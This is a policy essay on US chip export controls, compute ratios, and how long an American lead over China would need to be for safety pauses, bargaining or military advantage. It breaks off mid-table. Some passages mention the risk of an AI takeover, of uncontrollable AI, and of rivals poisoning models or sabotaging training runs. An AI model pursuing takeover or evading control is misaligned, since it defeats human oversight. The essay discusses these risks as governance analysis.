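# Semiconductor export controls as a means of keeping an AI takeoff inside one bloc

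## The chip controls and the claim made for them

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a license before selling China the most advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. Japan and the Netherlands, home to several of the main makers of these machines, have partly aligned their own rules with the US controls. The official reason for the controls is mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, revised the first rule in 2023. The revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, lists weapons design, surveillance and faster battlefield decisions among the uses of AI that worry the US government.

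Many supporters of the controls hope that if AI progress becomes very fast, the side with more computing power will pull ahead and stay ahead. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes planners who reason that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at nearly everything) will dominate for a century.

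### Why AI takes so much compute

Compute is the computing power available to train AI models, run them and do experiments. Most of it comes from specialized chips that do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. To train a model, a developer feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, slightly adjusts its billions of internal numbers, and repeats this over trillions of words. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip), according to CSIS, and a single leading model in 2030 may take millions.

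Developers also need compute for experiments. Researchers test designs and training recipes, usually at small scale, and many don't work. Running the finished model then takes more compute for every answer. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even in the United States, companies have used only a fraction of their compute to train their best models. It compares compute to factory equipment: a firm with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many of them or try out new ones freely. A chip shortage may therefore hardly show in a country's best model but still limit its experiments and how widely it can run its models.

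Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. Yet frontier models have continued to need more compute. Egan cites Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who said that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

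The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a common unit for adding up different chips, based on Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The H100e total for a set of identical chips is the number of chips multiplied by the ratio of one chip's peak 8-bit operations per second to the H100's. For example, *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

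The unit is based on chip specifications, but real performance also depends, sometimes heavily, on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's findings page *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute, counted in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold.

### The supply chain and its narrow points

*How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the production of an AI chip into design, fabrication and packaging. Nvidia, in California, dominates design but owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers.

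TSMC depends in turn on lithography machines, which use light to print chip patterns, and especially on those made by the Dutch company ASML. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and can print very fine features only by splitting a pattern into several overlaid exposures, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer features in fewer passes. They get their light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, and less than 1 percent of its energy reaches the wafer, which helps explain why no other company has brought one to market. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China.

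The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit right beside it, because ordinary memory cannot supply data fast enough. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, three firms supply HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. TSMC then packages the processor and memory together. There is little spare capacity in either HBM or packaging. Epoch AI found that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging, by value, in 2025. A Chinese designer that lost access to these suppliers would have few alternatives.

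The export controls are the work of a bloc, a group of countries that share chips and technology with each other and withhold them from others. The US government can forbid Nvidia to ship a chip, but it has no such direct authority over a factory in Taiwan or a machine builder in the Netherlands. To restrict those companies, it needs either their governments' cooperation or a rule that applies unusually far outside the United States.

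### How a US export control works

BIS begins with a performance threshold. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP), which Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, write as follows:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. *peak FLOPS*, a technical note on chip speeds, lists the H100 as having 528 processing units, each doing 1,024 operations per clock cycle, at 1.83 billion cycles a second. That comes to about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which already includes the doubling. Multiplying by the 16-bit length gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. A chip typically does twice as many operations a second at 8 bits as at 16,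 so its TPP is about the same.

A chip above the threshold needs a license. For China, officials review applications under a presumption of denial, but they can still approve them. The government can therefore change the flow of chips without changing the threshold, as it did in 2025 when it agreed to sales of two Nvidia chips, the H20 and later the much stronger H200. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations, and selling to them requires a license for a much wider range of goods.

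The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some chips made abroad by foreign companies. If a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan, the factory may need a US license to ship it, even though neither firm is American and the chip never enters the United States. This is because the factory uses American software and equipment, so US law treats the chip as a "direct product" of American technology. BIS first applied this version of the rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing by Congress's research staff. How well the rule works depends largely on whether the factory knows who its customer is. BIS has tried to help by naming warning signs, such as an order for a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but TSMC still made chips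 for Huawei that a proxy company had ordered.

### October 2022 to December 2024

The October 2022 rule covered chips that both had a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. These included Nvidia's two best chips, the A100 and H100. The rule also restricted the machines that make advanced chips and extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced computing. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to the restricted chips but legal to export because their links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek trained on the H800.

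In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed. It kept the TPP threshold of 4,800 and added a lower one for chips with high performance for their size, so that buyers could not get around the rule by combining many small chips. A data-center chip now also needs a license if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. For example, a data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimeters has a density of 6.7, so it needs a license. BIS also extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the new limits.

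In December 2024, BIS extended the controls up the supply chain by restricting exports of high-bandwidth memory to all of China. It also restricted more chipmaking tools, including some for deep ultraviolet lithography with repeated exposures. It applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, exempted countries with matching policies, and added 140 organizations to the Entity List. A month later, it issued the AI diffusion rule, a plan to license AI chip exports worldwide, which the Trump administration withdrew in May 2025.

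Roughly a year passed between each of these rules and the next. The Bureau of Industry and Security defends acting without long notice by arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. That is a fair argument, but closing a loophole still took twelve months. Such a lag is tolerable in ordinary times, but if AI capability were rising very fast, a year of legal sales through a loophole could take up most of the period when the controls matter most.

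### Takeoff in a firm, a bloc or the whole world

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises very fast, in most accounts because AI does much of the work of improving AI. AI systems write the code, propose experiments and interpret the results, and the resulting system does the next round better and faster. Compute determines how many copies of an AI researcher a developer can run and how many experiments those copies can carry out.

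How widely the gains from a takeoff spread is separate from how fast they come. In a local takeoff, one firm improves its AI so quickly that all others fall behind, even those in the same country. In a takeoff confined to one country or bloc, ideas, staff and chips move freely enough among the firms inside for several to keep pace, while firms outside cannot. In a global takeoff, methods, models and hardware spread so fast that developers in every major country stay close to the front.

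Chip controls restrict what crosses a border, so they don't affect the gap between American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They might turn a takeoff that would otherwise be global into one confined to the bloc. If a single American firm pulled far ahead of all the others, the takeoff would begin inside the bloc with or without controls, and the controls would affect only how soon China could follow.

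### The claim, and who disputes it

The case for the controls as a means of winning a takeoff requires three things to be true: the controls create a compute gap between the bloc and China, the gap gives the bloc a lead in capability, and the lead lasts through the takeoff. The lead is the number of months China needs to reach what the bloc's best AI can do now. Someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all three together about 51 percent.

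Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one between the two countries as a whole. But American firms would have bought more chips than Chinese firms even without the controls, so the controls can explain only part of the gap. The location of compute is also an imperfect guide to who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts three-quarters of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15 percent in China, but cautions that customers can use many of these systems from elsewhere.

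Whether a gap of this size yields a lead depends on which compute one counts. The CSIS essay treated national totals as the wrong measure. It projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, but argued that China could gather enough in one place to match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000 chips. Harithas expects this to stop working once training a single model takes millions of chips. RAND granted in 2025 that China would probably match American models that year, but argued that more compute would still let the United States run more "virtual employees" across its economy. Although RAND was writing mainly about economic power, the point also applies to a takeoff, since AI research is one of the jobs such employees would do. A country with several times as many virtual researchers might well improve its AI faster,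 although a follower can also assign a larger share of its chips to research.

Del Sozzo and colleagues are pessimistic, on historical grounds, about whether a lead would last. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery and know-how during the first industrial revolution, but rival industries still grew up in the United States and continental Europe. This precedent is good evidence against the idea that controls can deny rivals a technology permanently, but weaker evidence against the claim here, because a control that erodes over decades could still keep the takeoff inside one bloc if it came soon and was over in a few years.

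One camp in the policy debate wants to tighten the controls. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to the US House of Representatives, McGuire calls them among the most powerful tools Washington has in its technological competition with China. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would hold 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Another camp would sell chips to China so that Chinese developers keep depending on American suppliers. The Congressional Research Service reports this view without endorsing it, and it fits the commercial interest of Nvidia, whose chief executive has said he plans to sell China chips better than the H20.

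The third camp doubts that either course matters much, because it expects China to build its own chips and learn to need fewer of them whatever Washington does. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls have made limited progress toward their goals and have clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, show Chinese research shifting after 2022 toward methods that save compute. Because their evidence rests on timing, the effect of the controls is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which came out the month after the first rule and changed what AI researchers everywhere were working on.

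## Deciding how long a lead has to be

People disagree about whether chip controls work partly because they have different leads in mind. Six months might be ample for breaking into a rival's computer networks but far too short for negotiating a treaty. Published figures run from about three months to two years, but some are goals, others are forecasts, and the time is meant for different uses.

### What the lead is for

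Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) sets the most explicit goal, which is for American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. American models reach that lead in the first of the paper's two scenarios, in which Washington tightens the chip controls, obstructs Chinese use of restricted chips abroad, and makes it harder for Chinese developers to train on the outputs of American models. In the second, Washington does none of this, and Chinese models stay only a few months behind. China then gets more out of slightly weaker AI by putting it to work faster in its army and economy and by selling it cheaply abroad.

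Anthropic wants the longer lead mainly so that democracies can write the rules for AI while other countries are still choosing whose systems to adopt. It also expects the lead to deter aggression, give Washington leverage over Beijing, and relieve the pressure on developers to skip safety tests. In May the company estimated the American lead to be "at least several months," and by this standard merely keeping that lead would count as failure. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because Chinese developers sell cheaper competitors to its models.

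The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a companion to the group's 2025 takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, expects a much shorter lead, with China three to six months behind through 2028, even though the United States has about five times as much compute. The forecasters expect so small a gap because they assume China will pool most of its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. They still think strict enforcement could turn a slight lead that nearly vanishes by 2030 into a strong one that lasts to 2035 and beyond. But they fear most that nobody will be able to control the AI, and they would prefer that both countries stop racing. They value a lead mostly because it would let the leader go slower.

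Other advocates of an American lead also want it to be long enough that the United States could slow down and still be ahead. They consider two years comfortable and two months useless, since a country only two months ahead would hardly dare to stop and fix a safety problem. They also see the lead as a source of bargaining power. In their plan, once China could see that it had lost, Washington would offer it a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference, and China would accept limits on AI in return.

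The most demanding standard is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an advantage in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take control of the world. Bostrom argues that the lead this requires depends on how fast the takeoff is. If a takeoff lasts a few weeks, a project that is three months ahead will finish before the next one begins, but if it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time. The same reasoning applies to blocs. If a takeoff lasts a year and China's begins six months after America's, America's bloc has only the first half to itself.

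*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country overpower its rivals but leave their nuclear deterrents intact. A cyberweapon that wrecks a rival's infrastructure might achieve it. A "strategic monopoly," which is close to Bostrom's standard, would defeat the deterrents as well, perhaps by locating every hidden submarine or shooting down every missile.

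For either level, the leader has to train the model and then get a weapon into service before the follower catches up. Anthropic thinks a government could field a new AI capability within weeks. That is plausible for software that finds security holes, but building a missile shield normally takes years. History is not very encouraging either. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for 49 months, from July 1945 to August 1949, and did not use that time to stop the Soviet Union from getting them. AI might speed up weapons development enough to change this, or the leader might outgrow everyone else economically, as the researcher Tom Davidson argues.

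A month of lead is also worth more for some purposes when AI progress speeds up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI evaluation group METR that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it historically did. At that pace, a six-month lead covers as much progress as a year's lead once did. This helps a military planner, who cares about the difference in capability, but a diplomat or regulator still has only six months to act. Safety researchers are somewhere in between, because AI can do part of their work.

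The same forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. If they are right, a lead that does not reach 12 months until 2028 may come too late for the start of the takeoff.

### Spending the lead on safety

The safety argument can be checked with simple arithmetic. Suppose the bloc is L months ahead and wants to be at least R months ahead at the end. If China keeps up its pace, the bloc can slow down by up to L − R months. A lead of twelve months and a reserve of six would leave six months for safety work.

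A six-month lead may not be long enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers use the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead could cover.

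Anthropic provided a small test in November 2026, when it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models. No incident prompted the decision, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to projects such as alignment, as Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

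*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead China's models by more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is almost a quarter of a six-month lead. Yet in the AI Futures Project's model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland considers slightly too low. During the pause, the company can keep running experiments and improving its existing models.

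If the forecast is roughly right, Anthropic gave up very little of the American lead and gained very little time. The effect might be zero. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. But the forecast covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security work could be worth far more than three days if it prevented the theft of a finished model, because the thief would also gain much of the lead.

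Stronger measures would give more time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds a delay of about four months for superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

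In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would gain about a year, but think even that would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

The table compares these delays with two leads: 6 months, the low end of Amodei's range for the current lead, and 18 months, the midpoint of Anthropic's target range. The forecasts cover slightly different milestones, and the percentages assume that China does not slow down.

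| Measure | Modeled delay | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 1–2% | under 1% |
| 14-day wait | about 4 weeks | 15% | 5% |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | 58–83% | 19–28% |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | about 12 months | 200% | 67% |

The *AI 2027* lead of three to six months would barely cover the longer waiting period. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. On these numbers, that is true for the shorter wait, but a full year's delay would need roughly the lead that Anthropic hopes for in 2028. If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, China might slow down too, and the same lead would then allow a longer delay.

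A bigger difficulty is that chip controls don't hold back Anthropic's closest rivals, which are American. A lead over China therefore provides time for safety only if the leading American companies slow down together. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together.

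### Racing, bargaining and trust

Some critics doubt that a takeoff inside one bloc is desirable. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would become military domination, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. China might well race harder. If Chinese leaders believe that the bloc wants to dominate them, they will see each new restriction as confirmation and an American proposal to slow down as a trick.

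Reducing the chances of an agreement matters because an agreement could provide much more time than a lead. For example, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. As an illustration, if an agreement would gain ten years and chip denial cut its chances from 20 percent to 10 percent, the expected loss would be one year, equal to the low end of Anthropic's goal.

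Export controls could also improve the chances of an agreement. Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead, and Amodei wants to pursue them while "holding the line on export controls." Lifland would instead start by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try very hard to negotiate. The United States would resume only if that failed, going as slowly as it could without losing and trying to slow China down too.

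Whether a large lead makes a deal easier is disputed, and nobody has evidence from a comparable case that settles it. If China were far behind, it would have good reason to want a deal, since one would restrain the leader. But it would also fear an agreement that made its inferiority permanent, and the leader would have less reason to offer generous terms.

Ahead of a US-China dialogue in September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* argued that the two governments could define urgent safety concerns and share research even while they compete. That month the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that export controls don't rule out all cooperation. But a hotline is a much smaller concession than a slowdown, and Washington had by then agreed to sell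 China some fairly powerful chips, so the episode is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to much stricter controls.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri of Peking University disputes the idea of a durable lead. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that giving up safety rules for speed makes no sense. The figures are old by now, and a gap in scores does not translate directly into months. Abiri is also arguing against deregulation, which is meant to speed up the leader, whereas chip controls are meant to slow down the follower and don't require a government to weaken any safety rule at home. But if models spread as quickly as Abiri believes, the controls won't produce much of a lead to use either.

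### Sabotage and the exposure of Taiwan

A country that expects to lose the race may try to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance will invite sabotage from its rivals, and that this threat should deter every state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could escalate from secretly degrading a training run to bombing data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar escalation, from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains.

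A longer lead may not always be better. A gap of a few months gives China little reason to risk war, but if the gap threatened to become a strategic monopoly, China might think it had one last chance to act. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore rely on deterrence between the great powers and use chip controls mainly to keep AI away from terrorists and small pariah states.

A supporter of the controls can answer that the danger comes from American dominance, however the United States achieves it, and that the United States was ahead before the controls began. Attacking American data centers would also risk war with a nuclear power. The United States was in a similar position in the early 1960s, when it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program, but it held back and let China test a bomb in 1964. One case can't show that China would hold back too, particularly if it believed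 its own deterrent was about to stop working.

The leader could also try to reassure its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. It might hand valuable assets to a third party and forfeit them if it broke its word, or build weapons that physically cannot carry out a first strike. According to the paper, Washington is very unlikely to agree to any such measure today.

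Taiwan is the most exposed point, since almost all advanced AI chips come from there. Chip denial weakens one reason for China to leave the island's factories alone, because China loses less if a war destroys them when it cannot buy their best products. The bloc would lose a great deal in such a war. According to the Epoch AI figures above, the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. If production had stopped for that year and no old chips had been retired, the world would have ended it with about 38 percent of the compute it actually had (1 divided by 2.6).

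An attack on Taiwan would not put China ahead. The bloc would keep its existing chips, which outnumber China's several times over, and the war would do China enormous damage. Beijing would also consider many things besides AI chips in deciding whether to invade. The risk of an attack is greatest if Chinese leaders see the AI race as a matter of survival and conclude that stopping both sides is better than losing. More chip factories in the United States, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would make the bloc less dependent on Taiwan, but they take years to build and a takeoff could come sooner.

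### Standards to apply

- For safety, the lead has to cover the planned slowdown and a reserve. A year's delay with six months in reserve takes 18 months, and the leading companies in the bloc have to slow down together.
- For military advantage, the lead has to outlast the time it takes to put a particular weapon into service, which may be weeks for a cyberweapon and years for a missile shield.
- For setting rules or striking a bargain, Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is a reasonable target, provided that governments can finish negotiating in that time.
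- To keep a takeoff inside one bloc, the lead has to be longer than the takeoff and already exist when it starts, possibly in 2027.
- The controls deserve credit only for the months they add to the lead that the bloc would have had anyway, less the cost of any added risk of war or of a lost agreement.

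## Converting a compute ratio into months of lead

The standards above require leads of a few months to two years. Export controls affect the lead by changing the compute ratio (the bloc's compute divided by China's), which a short formula converts into months. The formula leaves out a great deal, but it shows how much each disagreement about the controls changes the estimated lead.

### The formula

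Let R be the compute ratio (in the safety arithmetic earlier, R was a reserve of months), and let G be the factor by which the follower's effective compute grows each year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a developer can double it either by buying twice as many chips or by finding a method that needs half as many. After t years the follower has G^t times the effective compute it started with. It reaches the leader's present level when that growth equals the ratio:

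G^t = R

t = ln(R) / ln(G)

Here t is the lead in years and ln is the natural logarithm.

The calculation assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that both sides start with equally good algorithms and divide their chips among uses in the same proportions, and that the follower grows at a steady rate. The leader's growth doesn't enter the calculation, because the lead is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Many published comparisons instead look backward, measuring how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The two figures agree only if both sides move at the same pace. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put Chinese models about six months behind by the backward measure, but expected them to need 11 months to match an American model released that April.

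Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The eight-month halving time that Egan reported for algorithms is equivalent to nearly threefold progress a year. If both sides get the same algorithms, G is about 5 × 3 = 15.

With a ratio of 5, the lead is then 1.61 / 2.71 = 0.59 years, or about 7 months. A ratio of 11, which is realistic for the two countries as a whole, gives a lead of about 11 months. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the current ratio between 9 and 12. A 12-month lead requires a ratio of 15, and a 24-month lead requires 15 × 15 = 225.

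If the follower gains nothing from better algorithms, only its hardware growth counts, so G falls to 5 and a compute ratio of 11 gives a lead of about 18 months. But algorithms may also improve faster than threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, G would be 50 and the same ratio would give a lead of about 7 months.

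| Compute ratio | Lead if G = 5 | Lead if G = 15 | Lead if G = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 11 | 18 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 15 | 20 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 225 | 40 months | 24 months | 17 months |

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount of time, about three months when G is 15, whether the ratio goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. Small errors in counting chips therefore have little effect, and a 20 percent error in the ratio changes the estimated lead by less than a month.

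The same property means that long leads require very large compute ratios. The Institute for Progress's ratio for 2026 with no exports and no smuggling is between 21 and 49, which would give a lead of 13 to 17 months even if it applied to all the chips in each country and not only to one year's output. This is within Anthropic's target range of 12 to 24 months, but a year's delay with six months in reserve needs a lead of 18 months, which requires a ratio of 58.

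The formula can also show how much of the lead comes from the controls. If, for illustration, the compute ratio is 11 with controls and would have been 5 without them, the controls account for only about three and a half of the 11 months of lead.

### What better algorithms do for each side

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why falling costs let followers catch up with old models without necessarily closing the gap with the leaders. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips and better algorithms both contributed. As a result, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and every developer can get more performance from the same budget (the "performance effect").

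Their example has a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, none of them can train a model with ability X. After one round of efficiency gains, the large investor can. After another, the company can too. Eventually the individual can as well, but by then the large investor has moved on to a much better model. In the formula, the access effect is part of G, and the performance effect is why R stays the same. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of a tenfold gap, which remains tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a new trick.

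Chip controls can delay a particular capability in China but can't keep it out permanently. If American AI learns to break into a certain kind of network, Chinese AI will probably learn to do the same some months later. By then the bloc would have better AI, which might have found and repaired the weak points in the bloc's networks. Pilz and colleagues warn that relying on better AI for protection works less well where attack is easier than defense. For example, a very good protein model may not find an antidote to a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed.

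The 18-month lead over a follower that gains nothing from algorithms applies only at the starting date, and the lead would keep growing from there. A year later the leader would still have 11 times the chips but also algorithms three times as good, so the follower's compute would have to grow 33-fold, which takes 26 months at fivefold a year. This case is extreme because it assumes that Chinese developers neither copy nor invent any better algorithms, which DeepSeek alone is enough to disprove.

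More realistically, each improvement may reach China after a delay. With G at 15, a constant six-month delay puts Chinese algorithms behind by a factor of 1.7 (the square root of 3) and lengthens the lead by a bit over two months, from about 11 months to 13. Halving China's compute would lengthen it slightly more. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that learned everything about a model on the day of its release would need a new training run, which might take three months.

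The figure of 15 may also be too low for a follower. Matching a level of capability is easier than reaching it first, because the follower knows it can be done and can train on the leader's outputs. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold a year. If those gains came on top of fivefold hardware growth, a ratio of 11 would give a lead of only five to seven months. The estimate relies on benchmark scores and few models, so it is a poor basis for a precise figure, but it is a reason not to treat 11 months as a cautious estimate.

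Copying has a drawback for the follower, which is that it depends on there being something new to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that makes some progress through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower's learning slows as the gap narrows, until only its own research is left. Let u be the speed of learning divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, and its own research continues at a constant speed:

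catch-up time / original lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

A follower that gets 80 percent of its progress from the leader has a u of 4, and the right-hand side is then about 2. If it starts six months behind, it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. The arithmetic in the previous section, in which China kept up its pace while the bloc slowed down, may therefore underestimate how long the bloc could pause without losing its lead.

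However, Gan took the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and worked out the 80 percent from there, so the 12 months are not an independent finding. The effect of compute in the model is more informative. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Chip denial would matter most when the leader slows down, since the follower then has to rely on its own experiments.

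### Countries and their largest projects

The calculation so far has used national totals, but a model comes from one developer, which has only part of its country's chips. The fivefold American advantage in the AI Futures Project's forecast is based on an estimate that in 2024 the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15 percent. Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had only about 15 percent of the world total, some of it used for things other than AI development, and OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent.

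The pooled Chinese project in the group's scenario, which starts to form in 2026, has 10 percent of world compute, and the largest American company has 15 to 20 percent. Although the ratio between the countries is still 5, the ratio between the leading projects is only 1.5 to 2. The formula converts this into a lead of two to three months if G is 15, or three to five months if G is 5. The group forecast three to six months.

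By this estimate, a merger could reduce the US lead more than extensive smuggling would, but it would be a drastic step. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the same scenario, estimated that in late 2024 China used about a fifth of its AI compute, or about 3 percent of the world total, to develop more general AI. To raise that 3 percent to 10, Beijing would have to take chips from rival companies and divert them from much of their current work, including work for paying customers. It would also have to make Nvidia and Huawei chips, which run different software, usable in the same project.

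China's existing program for pooling compute is far smaller. The National Unified Computing Power Network aimed for 300 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second) by 2025. CSIS expected five large American developers together to have about 30 times that much computing power in Nvidia chips at the end of 2024. Harithas suspects that China may have set the target low to avoid alarming Washington.

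Individual sites don't yet show such a concentration. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a big Huawei data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data center. The ratio is about 14 to 1. This is only a rough guide to the ratio between projects, because a developer can use several sites.

American compute is also becoming more concentrated, without any government merging it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers together used less than half. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. If their combined share started at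 20 percent and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 80 percent within five years. Companies can also gain compute by renting it from competitors, as Anthropic did when it rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center.

If one American developer reached 30 percent of world compute while a merged Chinese project had 10 percent, the ratio would be 3 and the lead would be about five months. The table compares this with the other ratios.

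| What is compared | Ratio | Lead if G = 15 | Lead if G = 5 |
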